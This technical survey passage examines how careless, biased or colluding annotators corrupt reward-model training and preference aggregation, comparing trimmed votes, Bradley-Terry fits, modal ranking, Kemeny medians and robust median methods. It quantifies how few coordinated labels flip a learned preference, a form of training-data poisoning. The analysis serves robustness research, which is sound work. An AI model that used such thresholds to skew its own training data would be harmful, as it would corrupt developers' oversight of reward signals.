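The three-closest rule works well against careless annotators because independent mistakes are seldom close together. Suppose two of five annotators are honest and enter 2 on the scale from −3 to 3, while three careless ones enter −3, −1 and 3. The three closest labels are 2, 2 and 3, and their average rounds to 2, the same result as without the careless labels.

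Two colluding annotators out of five can do more harm than three careless ones. For example, the three honest annotators might give ratings of 2, 3 and 4 on HelpSteer2's scale from 0 to 4.

| Honest ratings | Other two ratings | Mean of all five | Median | Mean of the three closest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 0 and 4 (careless) | 2.6 | 3 | 3.67 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 1 and 1 (colluding) | 2.2 | 2 | 1.33 |
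| 3, 3, 3 | 0 and 0 (colluding) | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, the three closest ratings are 1, 1 and 2. They span one point while the honest ratings span two, so the rule discards two honest ratings and keeps both false ones. The result is much further from the honest average of 3 than the mean or median of all five ratings, yet it passes the disagreement filter and raises the measured agreement. In the third row, the honest annotators agree exactly, and the colluders have no effect.

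On direct comparisons, two colluders cannot reverse the result if the three honest annotators all favour the same response, because a comparison is kept only if at least three labels fall on one side. If both colluders enter −2, they win whenever at least one honest annotator favours their response. An honest label of −1, −2 or −3 is within one point of theirs, while any three labels that mix positive and negative span at least two points. If honest annotators split 70–30, the colluders win 66% of the time, the same as under a simple majority vote. Without the colluders, the three honest annotators would all choose the wrong response only 2.7% of the time.

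Panels like this are common. When 20% of the annotators in the pool are bad, 20.5% of five-label panels contain exactly two of them. A shared instruction such as "rate the longer answer better", or a shared taste, can make their labels agree even if they don't know each other or discuss individual tasks.

Removing annotators who consistently disagree with others, as Scale AI did, uses evidence from many comparisons and can catch people whom no single panel would expose. In a pool where honest annotators split 70–30 and 20% of annotators always pick the worse response, an honest annotator agrees with a randomly chosen colleague 52% of the time and an adversarial one 44% of the time. This gap reaches twice the sampling error after about 140 checks against a colleague. An annotator who is dishonest on only one topic would show a much smaller gap, and could remain in the pool while deciding comparisons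 on that topic.

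## How much harm do wrong labels do to a reward model that averages them?

Most preference datasets have too few labels per comparison for a vote to remove the wrong ones. Wrong labels therefore reach the reward model, and the harm depends on how training averages them with the rest. Random mistakes mostly weaken the reward, while mistakes that lean one way can also add preferences to it that honest annotators never expressed. The accuracy figures that developers usually check can fail to reveal either problem.

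### How far one label can move the fit

Suppose the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of measurable features of a response, such as its length. Write w for the weights and d for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The margin is m = w·d (each difference times its weight, added up), and the label contributes log σ(m) to the log-likelihood. The derivative of log σ(m) is 1 − σ(m), which equals σ(−m), and the derivative of m with respect to the weights is d. The label's gradient, which is the direction and strength of its pull on the weights, is therefore

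σ(−m) d.

The factor σ(−m) is the probability that the current weights give to the opposite label. It is 0.05 if the label agrees with a margin of 3 and 0.95 if it contradicts one. Because it never exceeds 1, a label's contribution σ(−m)d is never larger than the feature difference d, though d itself has no upper limit. Reversing a label replaces σ(−m)d with −σ(m)d, and because σ(m) and σ(−m) add up to 1, the change is exactly −d. The immediate effect of a reversed label therefore depends on how different the two responses are, regardless of the margin the model gave them.

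The change in the weight is the pull divided by the curvature of the log-likelihood (with several features, the pull is multiplied by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives). This formula is the influence function from robust statistics, with a label in place of a data value. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) apply it to reward models built on language models. For one feature, the curvature is the sum of σ(m)(1 − σ(m))d² over all labels. If few comparisons differ on that feature, the curvature is small and one label can change the weight a lot.

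Take a single feature and 100 comparisons in which the two responses differ by one unit. If annotators choose the response with more of the feature in 80 of them, the fitted weight is log 4, or 1.39. One extra label against the feature on an ordinary comparison lowers the weight to 1.34. If the two responses differ by ten units instead, one extra label lowers it to 0.85, as much as reversing ten of the ordinary labels would. (The influence formula predicts drops of 0.05 and 0.63. The actual drops are 0.05 and 0.54.)

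Bringing the weight to zero takes 60 ordinary bad labels, or 37.5% of the total, which is the reversal threshold for an 80–20 split. It takes only six bad labels, less than 6% of the total, if they are on comparisons with a ten-unit difference. At w = 0 every σ(−m) is one half, so the gradient is half the sum of the feature differences, and the fitted weight has the same sign as their mean. One bad label on a comparison with a difference of more than 60 units would therefore reverse the weight's sign.

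Language models normally rescale the output of their last layer, which limits d for the reward model's final step. But training usually adjusts earlier layers too, so the rescaling gives no simple limit for the whole network.

On a leaderboard, the features only record which two chatbots took part, so every d has the same size and a vote's effect depends on σ(−m). Huang and colleagues found that deleting just two of 57,477 votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to the chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them it rose from second place to first, although it had been in more comparisons than any other model. An AI judge rated both votes as atypical, but they may have been honest.

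### Random errors

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of the harm wrong labels do. It begins with an experiment on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they were asked for their reasons. They noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. In 21% of cases their reasons fitted the response they had rejected, and in about 35% their reasons fitted the one they had chosen.

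This shows how rarely people would catch a recording error. It gives no estimate of how many labels in real datasets are wrong, because the swap came after the participants had made their choices.

Wu then trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a random 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs. The base models were DeBERTa-v3-base, with 86 million parameters, and Gemma-2-2B, with about two billion. Wu trained each several times and tested it on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels. The average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected responses fell to half its original size at a swap rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

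Pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scores the chosen response higher, changed much less. It fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It dropped to chance only at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Averaging would produce this pattern. Reversing a random share s of labels multiplies a preference's distance from one half by 1 − 2s. The margin shrinks but keeps its sign, so accuracy, which depends only on the sign, doesn't change. For a mild preference, the margin is roughly proportional to the distance from one half, so it halves when about 25% of labels are reversed. It halves at 19% for a 90% preference and at 8% for a 99% preference.

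DeBERTa's 16.3% is within this range, but Gemma's 32.6% is higher than expected from the formula. Wu thinks larger models may be more robust, but the two models also differ in architecture and training settings, so comparing them can't establish whether size explains the difference. Gemma's margins also may not have reached the values the formula assumes after a single pass through the data.

Wrong labels do harm when they change a reward model's margins unevenly. Shrinking every margin by half need not do harm, because the ranking of responses stays the same and a developer can compensate by halving the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's preference differed from the clean model's on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% swapped, it differed on 20%. DeBERTa also relied more on length, with the correlation between a response's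 length and its reward rising from 0.16 with no swaps to 0.29 with 30% swapped. Random errors can thus give a reward model a bias that the wrong labels did not have, because they weaken the evidence for other qualities.

Wu also used the reward models to choose outputs. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 responses, a reward model picked its highest-scoring one, and a reward model trained on unswapped labels judged the choice. Picking this way improved the judge's score by 0.335 when the labels were clean and by almost nothing when half were swapped. But every reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, even the one trained on half-swapped labels. A developer watching only those scores would see steady improvement. (The judge was itself trained on HH-RLHF, so the test measures departure from clean training rather than from what people want.)

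Wu swapped 30% of the labels on either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping labels on the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the large-margin pairs left it largely intact. The linear calculation suggests instead that reversing the clearest preferences should do the most damage, because reversing a label changes the gradient by −d, and the part of this change that works against the current weights is proportional to the margin. Until someone replicates Wu's result, it is weak evidence that close comparisons are more vulnerable to wrong labels.

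Afsharrad and colleagues ran a similar test with graded labels. They trained their own ordinal model, which learns the boundaries between grades, on HelpSteer2 preferences graded from −3 to 3. They corrupted labels either by moving them up or down one grade or by replacing them with grades drawn at random from the whole scale. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench.

| Labels changed | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
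|---|---|---|
| none | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one grade did no measurable harm. The best score in that column comes from the most corrupted data, which suggests that differences of two or three points between runs mean little. Afsharrad and colleagues call this noise systematic, but each label was as likely to move up as down, so the shifts average out. A one-grade shift also cannot reverse a preference, though it can turn a slight one into a tie.

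Random replacement is more harmful, though the percentages in the first column overstate how many labels are reversed. Three of the seven possible grades favour the wrong response, so replacing half of the labels reverses about 21% of all labels and turns another 7% into ties. This lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. Afsharrad and colleagues tested only their own loss under noise, so the results don't show whether it resists noise better than ordinary Bradley-Terry training.

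### Errors that lean one way

All these errors were random in direction, but a small example shows what changes when they are not. Suppose the two responses in each pair differ by one unit in quality and one unit in length, and the better response is longer in half of the pairs. Honest annotators, who make up 80% of all annotators, choose the better response 90% of the time and ignore length. The table compares four possibilities for the other 20%. The weights come from a Bradley-Terry fit with plenty of data and no regularization penalty.

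| The other 20% of annotators | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| are honest too | 2.20 | 0 | 100% |
| guess | 1.52 | 0 | 100% |
| always choose the worse response | 0.94 | 0 | 100% |
| always choose the longer response | 1.69 | 0.75 | 100% |

Accuracy is the same in all four cases. The average margin in favour of the better response equals the weight on quality, so by that measure annotators who always choose the longer response do less harm than annotators who guess. But only their labels produce a reward model that rewards length. That model scores a worse response above one that is a unit better if the worse response is more than 2.3 units longer. Test pairs that differ by only one unit never reveal this, but a language model trained on the reward can learn to write responses of any length.

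Wu's halving rates therefore do not apply to a systematically wrong minority. Accuracy still fails to reveal the damage, and here the average margin does too. To find the problem, a developer would need test pairs in which a much longer response is clearly worse.

Taking a majority vote on each pair before training does not necessarily help. With three labels per pair, the majority is right about 90% of the time, compared with 82% for a single label. But the better response is shorter in about nine in ten of the remaining errors, up from just under eight in ten. Fitting Bradley-Terry to the majority labels gives weights of 2.72 for quality and 1.27 for length, so a response now needs to be only 2.1 units longer to make up for being one unit worse in quality. The vote has removed many wrong labels but slightly increased the relative reward for length.

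Min and colleagues created errors of this kind in real data. They took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses. In a second version, they reversed 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They then calculated how much each label raised the reward model's error on a separate set of trusted comparisons. The labels that raised it most were likely to be the reversed ones, and this method was better at finding them than GPT-4o or standard outlier detectors.

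The method needs trusted comparisons free of the bias. For length, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. If the trusted comparisons shared the annotators' taste for length, the biased labels would lower the error on them and appear useful. When the researchers applied the method to the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of 100 flagged labels to be wrong. This shows that such errors occur without anyone planting them, but it doesn't estimate the overall error rate, because the method had picked out suspicious labels.

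*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain mean with two aggregators that learn from data how to combine ratings. Ten AI judges rated responses on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. Each method combined these ratings to predict the overall ratings given by 14 people simulated by a language model. On 2,000 examples, the mean explained 50% of the variation in the overall ratings, and the learned aggregators explained about 58%.

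Sprejer and colleagues then distorted the judges' scores, making them too harsh, too generous or too close to the middle of the scale. The share of variation that the mean explained fell by as much as 40%, while the learned aggregators stayed fairly stable. This test is harder on the mean than a preference task would be. The distortions kept each judge's ratings in the same order, but the evaluation metric penalises ratings that are all too high or too low. A reward model depends only on differences, so adding a point to every rating would not change which response wins. None of the distortions made a judge favour a particular kind of response, such as longer ones.

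The learned aggregators did worse when the ratings they learned from were biased. Random noise of about three points on a ten-point scale had little effect. With noise in 30% of the simulated people, the aggregators still explained more than half of the variation. But they explained less than 40% when half of the simulated people consistently rated too high or too low, or avoided the ends of the scale. An aggregator can learn to discount a biased judge only if its training ratings are right, and in RLHF those ratings are usually the same human labels whose reliability is in doubt.

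None of these experiments involved annotators who coordinated their labels. Consistent bias has the same effect as coordination when the colluders follow a fixed rule such as "choose the longer answer". Experiments with consistent bias understate the damage if colluders choose which comparisons to mislabel, because a few labels on unusual comparisons can affect the reward model more than many labels on ordinary ones.

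### When the majority moves as well

In real data, less reliable annotators may also lean in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (by Bijean Ghafouri and three colleagues) first shows how often people contradict themselves. In PRISM, a dataset of rated conversations with chatbots, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The paper counts two ratings of very similar items as inconsistent if they differ by at least 15 points out of 100. By that standard, the typical PRISM annotator rated 56% of such pairs inconsistently.

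If these contradictions were random, they would mostly cancel out. To test this, Ghafouri and colleagues used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. The researchers grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme compared with a random selection of that person's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average.

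Removing the inconsistent half of the annotators would move the overall mean by about 6.6 points, half of the 13.19-point gap between the two halves. The abstract incorrectly describes the full gap as the shift from filtering out inconsistent annotators.

Filtering annotators by consistency also changed the majority label. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, the majority changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when the panels came only from the consistent half, and on 11 prompts when they came only from the inconsistent half. The paper's headline figure, that filtering flips the majority classification for 18.6% of prompts, appears to combine the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

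Either way, taking a majority instead of a mean did not stop the less consistent annotators from affecting the result. They were more lenient as a group, so on close prompts their votes added up instead of cancelling. PluriHarms has many close prompts by design, since Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of its prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm. A dataset of clearer cases would probably show fewer changes. Even a random half of the annotators would change the majority on some prompts this close.

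It is also doubtful that the inconsistent annotators were wrong. Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different ratings. Someone who separates mild questions about self-harm from dangerous ones will give more varied ratings within that theme than someone who rates them all as harmful. The measure may therefore count some discernment as inconsistency, which would help explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

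Age, education, politics and the other traits the researchers examined explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. The paper also leaves open whether removing or down-weighting these annotators would produce a better reward model. Keeping them makes the reward too lenient if they are mistaken, but removing them makes it too strict if they merely judge harm differently. Neither the mean nor the majority label can show which is true.

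## Can the mode be taken over whole rankings?

A majority vote on each pair discards information about how one annotator's judgements of different pairs fit together. Complete rankings, such as those from InstructGPT's labellers, keep that information. If several people ranked the same outputs, a developer could look for the most common ranking instead of the most common answer on each pair. The two methods give the same result for two outputs but can favour different outputs when there are three or more.

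In *Modal Ranking*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2014) study the rule that outputs the ranking that the most voters submitted. They had crowdsourcing in mind, where the options have a true order and each voter reports it with errors. They prove that in one respect no comparable rule is as robust.

### The theorem

A ballot is one voter's complete ranking. A noise model gives the probability of every possible ballot for each possible true ranking. Caragiannis and colleagues consider all noise models in which ballots closer to the true ranking are more likely. They allow any distance measure that meets the usual requirements, such as being zero only between identical rankings. The ballots are independent draws from one such model. A rule passes their test if, under every such model, its probability of outputting the true ranking approaches 1 as the number of ballots grows.

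With three or more options, modal ranking is the only rule that passes within a family made up of three groups:

- Generalised scoring rules turn each ballot into a list of numbers, add up the lists and choose a ranking from the order of the totals. They must also have "no holes": a rule that gives the same ranking for almost all vote shares around a point must give it at that point too.
- Some rules follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a complete order.
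- Others put one option above another if, for every k, more voters place it in their top k, whenever this produces a complete order.

The family includes most well-known rules, among them the Borda count, whose ranking standard reward training reproduces. (Rules may handle ties for the most common ranking in any way, because such ties disappear in the limit.)

One direction of the proof is short. The true ranking is at distance zero from itself and every other ranking is further away, so the true ranking is the single most likely ballot. With enough independent votes, it is also the most common one.

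For the other direction, suppose a generalised scoring rule without holes passes the test, and take any set of ballots with a single most common ranking.

1. Build a noise model in which that ranking is the truth and each ballot's probability equals its share of the set. A distance that grows with the difference between two rankings' vote counts makes this a permitted model.
2. Draw many votes from the model. Because the rule passes the test, it must output the most common ranking.
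3. The shares among the new votes scatter around the original shares in every direction. The rule must therefore give this answer for almost all shares close to the original ones.
4. Since the rule has no holes, it gives the same answer on the original ballots, just as modal ranking does.

An example in a longer version of the paper rules out every method based on pairwise majorities. In this example, the true ranking is B, A, C.

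| Ballot | Probability |
|---|---|
| B, A, C | 4/9 |
| A, B, C | 3/9 |
| A, C, B | 2/9 |

A beats B with 5/9 of the votes, B beats C with 7/9, and A always beats C. Pairwise majorities therefore give the ranking A, B, C however many people vote, while the mode gives the true ranking, which is B, A, C.

The noise in this example is peculiar, though, because the ballot A, C, B reverses two of the true ranking's three pairs and has a probability of 2/9, while B, C, A reverses only one pair and never occurs. If distance means the number of reversed pairs (the Kendall tau distance), this cannot happen, and pairwise majorities also find the truth. If A is truly above B, each ballot that has A above B can be matched with the one that swaps them. The swap always increases the number of reversed pairs, so the ballot with A above B is the likelier of the two, and most voters put A above B.

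Caragiannis and colleagues had shown earlier that all the rules in the second and third groups succeed under three popular distances. Modal ranking is unique only because the theorem also covers unusual distances. They defend including these on the grounds that nobody knows what form a crowd's errors will take. This is reasonable, but the same uncertainty applies to the assumption that the true ranking is the most likely ballot.

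### Three identical ballots

Colluders' ballots are not independent draws from a noise model, so the theorem offers no protection against them. It also needs far more votes than a preference dataset has for any one prompt, since even five options can be ranked in 120 ways. Caragiannis and colleagues acknowledge that unless voters vastly outnumber options, every ranking is likely to appear at most once, and then the rule gives no useful guidance.

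In the invented example below, ten honest annotators and three colluders rank five outputs. Every honest ballot differs from the order A, B, C, D, E by at most two swaps of adjacent outputs.

| Ballot | Votes |
|---|---|
| ABCDE | 2 |
| BACDE, ACBDE, ABDCE, ABCED, BADCE, ACBED, BCADE, ACDBE | 1 each |
| EDCBA (colluders) | 3 |

The most common ranking is the one the colluders submitted, with three of the 13 votes, and it reverses every pair. Pairwise majorities still give the order A, B, C, D, E. The closest majorities are A over B and B over C, both seven to six, so a fourth colluder would have produced ties.

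*Secure Order Based Voting Using Distributed Tallying* (2022) describes modal ranking as a plurality vote in which every possible ranking is a candidate. The formula for the reversal threshold, Δ/(1 + Δ), therefore applies to whole rankings, with Δ as the honest margin between the true ranking and the one the colluders submit. Only identical rankings count together, so honest voters who nearly agree still split their votes. With many candidates, even the leading one has a small share, so Δ is small.

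The table estimates this using the Mallows model, a standard noise model for rankings. In this model, a ballot's probability is proportional to φ^d, where d is the number of pairs on which the ballot differs from the true ranking and φ lies between 0 (no errors) and 1 (pure chance). The table uses φ = 0.5 and assumes unlimited honest ballots. At this φ, two honest annotators ranking five options agree on about 64% of pairs, somewhat less than InstructGPT's labellers did.

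| Options | Possible rankings | Honest ballots that are exactly right | Bad share that makes the reverse ranking the mode | Bad share that changes any pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 24 | 20% | 17% | 25% |
| 5 | 120 | 10% | 9% | 25% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 2.7% | 2.6% | 25% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 25% |

With nine outputs, colluders making up less than 1% of annotators can completely reverse the modal ranking, while reversing even the closest pairwise majority takes 25%. Colluders need fewer ballots to make a smaller change to the ranking. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of five takes about 5% of the ballots.

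### When majorities form a cycle

Pairwise majorities have a problem of their own. Suppose three annotators rank three outputs as follows:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function that agreed with all three majorities would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Bradley-Terry training gives the three outputs equal rewards because each wins and loses equally often, so it predicts an even split on pairs that divide two to one. Modal ranking cannot produce a cycle, since it always returns a ballot somebody submitted, but here it ends in a three-way tie.

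A single bad ballot can create a cycle. If the third annotator is an adversary, their vote decides two of the three pairs, because the two honest annotators agree only that B beats C.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. Under mild assumptions, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) restates this result as if it concerned the number of annotators, but adding annotators does not make a cycle inevitable. With three options and completely random ballots, the probability levels off at about 9% as annotators are added.

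### The Kemeny median

The Kemeny median resolves cycles by choosing the ranking with the smallest total Kendall tau distance to the ballots. *Beyond Kemeny Medians* (2026) compares it to the ordinary median, which minimises the total absolute distance to a set of numbers. If the pairwise majorities form a complete order, the Kemeny median is that order. In the three-annotator cycle, each submitted ranking disagrees with the ballots on four pairs in total, so the three tie. The other three possible rankings each disagree on five.

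The Kemeny median can also estimate a mode. In a Mallows model, the true ranking is the most likely ballot, and the Kemeny median is its maximum-likelihood estimate. It uses how every ballot orders each pair of items, so it doesn't need any two ballots to be identical. The kernel mode has a similar advantage over counting repeated values when ratings have decimals.

*Byzantine Preferential Voting* (2018) states that the Kemeny median is also monotonic, meaning that moving an option up on a ballot never moves it down in the result, and argues that this makes the rule more robust to malicious voters. Modal ranking is not monotonic. Suppose four annotators submit A, B, C and three submit A, C, B. The most common ranking is A, B, C, so B comes second. If two of the first four then move B to the top of their ballots, the most common ranking becomes A, C, B, and B falls to last place.

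The drawback is that finding a Kemeny median is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. With nine outputs, though, a computer can check all 362,880 rankings.

### How much contamination moves a ranking?

The distance between two rankings of the same options is bounded, so the classical breakdown point does not apply to them. In *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis*, Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues (2023) replace it with a breakdown function. For each δ between 0 and 1, it gives the smallest share of ballots that an attacker must change to reverse at least a share δ of the pairs in the consensus ranking. Ke and Avella Medina's threshold breakdown point applies the same idea to numbers.

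Goibert and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds for the Kemeny median. The upper bound comes from a simple attack that replaces some of the ballots matching the current median with the reverse of that median. In one example with four options, changing less than 5% of the distribution reverses more than half of the pairs. Medians based on other distances, including the Borda count, were not uniformly better or worse.

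The result depends heavily on how the honest ballots are distributed. If nearly all of them are identical, an attacker has to change a large share to have any effect. If they are spread almost evenly over all rankings, a small change can reverse the whole consensus. Goibert and colleagues also consider a case between these extremes, where the ballots are concentrated on two rankings that differ only in the order of two adjacent items. Most of the consensus is then secure, but a small change is enough to reverse those two items. They compare this to fake reviews, which can easily lift a product above its closest competitors.

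Their remedy is to allow ties. Their algorithm, Downward Merge, starts with the Kemeny median and groups options as tied if the share of voters preferring one to the other is within a set tolerance of one half. Two options can each be close enough to a third to tie with it, but not close enough to tie with each other. In their example, the median is A, B, C, D, with 52% of voters preferring B to C, 51% preferring C to D, and 70% preferring B to D. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the algorithm can tie B with C or C with D, but not all three.

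In tests with four options, allowing ties in the consensus ranking made it much more robust and barely increased its average distance to the ballots. This held both when two rankings were nearly tied and when preferences were randomly generated. With a very wide tolerance, all the options are tied, so adversarial annotators can't change the result, but it is useless because it doesn't show which options are preferred.

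The measured gain needs qualifying because the distance used to define breakdown for tied rankings counts no damage when an attack turns a tie into a strict preference, even though an attacker who wants A above B has then succeeded. An alternative version of the distance counts such changes at half weight. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* (2026) treats a tie as indifference, but annotators may instead be split into two camps with strong and opposite preferences. For training, a developer could discard tied pairs or give them a soft label of one half. Either choice would keep a few colluders from giving a close pair a full-strength label.

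### Experiments from 2026

*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst and colleagues, 2026) defines an empirical version of the breakdown function for a finite set of N ballots. The paper studies networks in which each device holds one ranking and repeatedly averages its information with a neighbour's. Its two main rules are the Borda count, which orders options by average position, and Copeland's method, which orders them by pairwise majorities won minus those lost.

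The proven lower bound on the share of ballots that an attacker must change to alter the result is very cautious. For Copeland's method with seven options and a Mallows model with φ = 0.6, the bound is 1.4%. With unlimited ballots, an attacker who can choose which ones to overwrite needs 12.5%, because 62.5% of honest voters correctly order any two options adjacent in the true ranking, and the attacker must reduce that share to 50%.

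The simulations replaced randomly chosen ballots with the exact reverse of the true ranking and recorded the smallest share of reversed ballots at which any trial got at least one pair wrong. With 500 voters, this share was between 8% and 16%, depending on the rule and the number of options. With 100 voters, it was 1% in every case, the lowest share tested. The 1% result is weak evidence about attacks because some trials would fail even with no reversed ballots. With 100 honest ballots at this noise level, the majority gets a given pair of neighbouring options wrong by chance about 0.4% of the time, and there were 1,000 trials.

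They also compared four rules without a network, using 100 ballots on eight options and φ = 0.5. They report replacing 30% of the ballots with either random rankings or the reverse of the true ranking. The table gives the average number of pairs, out of 28, that each result ordered differently from the true ranking.

| Rule | Random ballots | Reversed ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Kemeny median | 0.06 | 0.58 |
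| Copeland | 0.07 | 0.59 |
| Borda count | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| Median position of each option | 1.04 | 1.26 |

The gap between Kemeny and Copeland is far too small to measure with 100 trials, but both did clearly better than the Borda count, which averages positions.

The errors for reversed ballots look too low for the stated set-up. At φ = 0.5, two thirds of honest voters order two neighbouring items correctly, so 70 honest voters supply about 47 correct votes out of 100. The majority should usually be wrong on neighbouring pairs, and every rule that depends on majorities should make several errors. An average error of 0.6 would fit a contamination share of about 15%. The order of the rules may still be right, but these figures don't show that any of them withstands 30% of coordinated ballots.

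Le Caillec and colleagues did not include modal ranking. With eight options and φ = 0.5, only about one of the 70 honest ballots would match the true ranking exactly, so 30 identical reversed ballots would win easily.

### Colluders who see every ballot

*Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics* (Liu and Moitra, 2021) gives a guarantee that does cover collusion. It assumes that honest ballots come from a Mallows model with unknown φ and an unknown true ranking. An adversary with unlimited computing power then inspects all the ballots and replaces up to a share ε of them with any ballots it chooses.

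They measure error by listing each option's position in the true ranking and in the estimate, and taking the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists. Exchanging two neighbours moves each by one place and gives an error of √2. If ε is below 0.1 and there are enough ballots, their algorithm's error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

ε log(1/ε) / (1 − φ).

The number of options does not appear in this bound. That matters for long lists, where neighbouring options may be almost tied and a small coalition could otherwise reverse many adjacent pairs at once.

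The algorithm treats each ballot as a list of positions, robustly estimates the mean list, and sorts the options by the result. To recognise suspicious ballots, it needs an estimate of how positions vary together across honest ballots, which depends on the true ranking. It starts with a rough estimate of the ranking, uses that to calculate the expected variation, improves the ranking estimate, and repeats.

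No method could do much better. Liu and Moitra prove that two Mallows models whose true rankings are a distance D apart overlap so much that changing a share of roughly (1 − φ)D of the ballots turns one into the other. If more than that share can be changed, it is impossible to tell from the ballots which ranking was the true one. Similarly, when a sample is mixed equally with a shifted copy of itself, no estimator of location can tell which half is the original.

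The guarantee also does not make honesty every voter's best policy. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, if three or more options can win, some voter can sometimes gain by lying unless a single voter always decides. Liu and Moitra instead limit how far a coalition of up to a tenth of the voters can move the result.

For lists as short as InstructGPT's, a majority vote on each pair may do just as well. Liu and Moitra point out that this is enough when 1 − φ is large compared with ε. In a Mallows model, a share 1/(1 + φ) of honest voters orders two neighbouring items correctly. If φ is at most two thirds, that share is at least 60%, and an adversary who changes fewer than 10% of the ballots cannot reverse any pair. If the Mallows model described InstructGPT's labellers, they agreed often enough to put φ below two thirds.

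That condition is strong, because the model gives all honest annotators the same underlying ranking and treats their differences as noise. The algorithm also needs about (n/ε)² ballots for n options, times logarithmic factors. For one prompt with nine outputs and 5% bad ballots, that is 32,400 complete rankings before the logarithmic factors.

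## Do medians, loss corrections or models of each annotator resist better?

Robust rules for aggregating whole rankings can need thousands of ballots on a single prompt. Preference datasets have only a few labels per prompt, but the same annotator often labels hundreds of prompts. A developer can use those labels together by fitting a reward to each annotator and taking the median of the rewards, or by estimating how reliable each annotator is. The developer can also keep one shared reward and change the training loss so that doubtful labels have less effect on the reward.

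### A median over annotators' rewards

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that under standard training, which pools everyone's labels, an annotator gains by labelling as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and that the gain keeps growing with the exaggeration. With A/B labels, annotators whose honest choices would vary can exaggerate by picking their favoured response more consistently.

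An annotator can also gain by misreporting the direction of a preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two annotators and two features. Annotator 1 values only the first feature, and annotator 2 values only the second. Policy a scores 1/2 on both features, and policy b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. With honest reports, a has a total value of 1 and b has 3/4, so a wins and annotator 1 gets 1/2. If annotator 1 pretends to dislike the second feature, the reported total for a drops to 1/2 while b's stays at 3/4, so b wins and annotator 1 gets 3/4.

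A method is strategyproof if no annotator can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare in the worst case. The proof converts the training method into a voting rule. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, that rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options, which may be worthless to everyone. As an example of the first case, suppose the rule follows one of ten annotators, who values X at 1 and Y at 0.99, while the other nine value X at 0 and Y at 1. The rule picks X, whose average value of 0.1 is about 1/10 of Y's 0.999.

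Their own method, the pessimistic median of maximum-likelihood estimates, avoids this result by adding an assumption and settling for approximate strategyproofness. It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear reward to each annotator's labels, with one weight per feature.
2. Put a confidence region around each annotator's weights. Its width shrinks roughly as √(d/n), for d features and n labels per annotator.
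3. Take one point from each region and compute the median weight for each feature separately. Do this for every possible choice of points.
4. Score each policy by its lowest return under any of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

The extra assumption is that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. If the fits are accurate, the best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. The median is positive when more than half of the annotators have a positive weight, so the method amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Annotators gain nothing by exaggerating their preferences, because only the sign of each weight affects the result.

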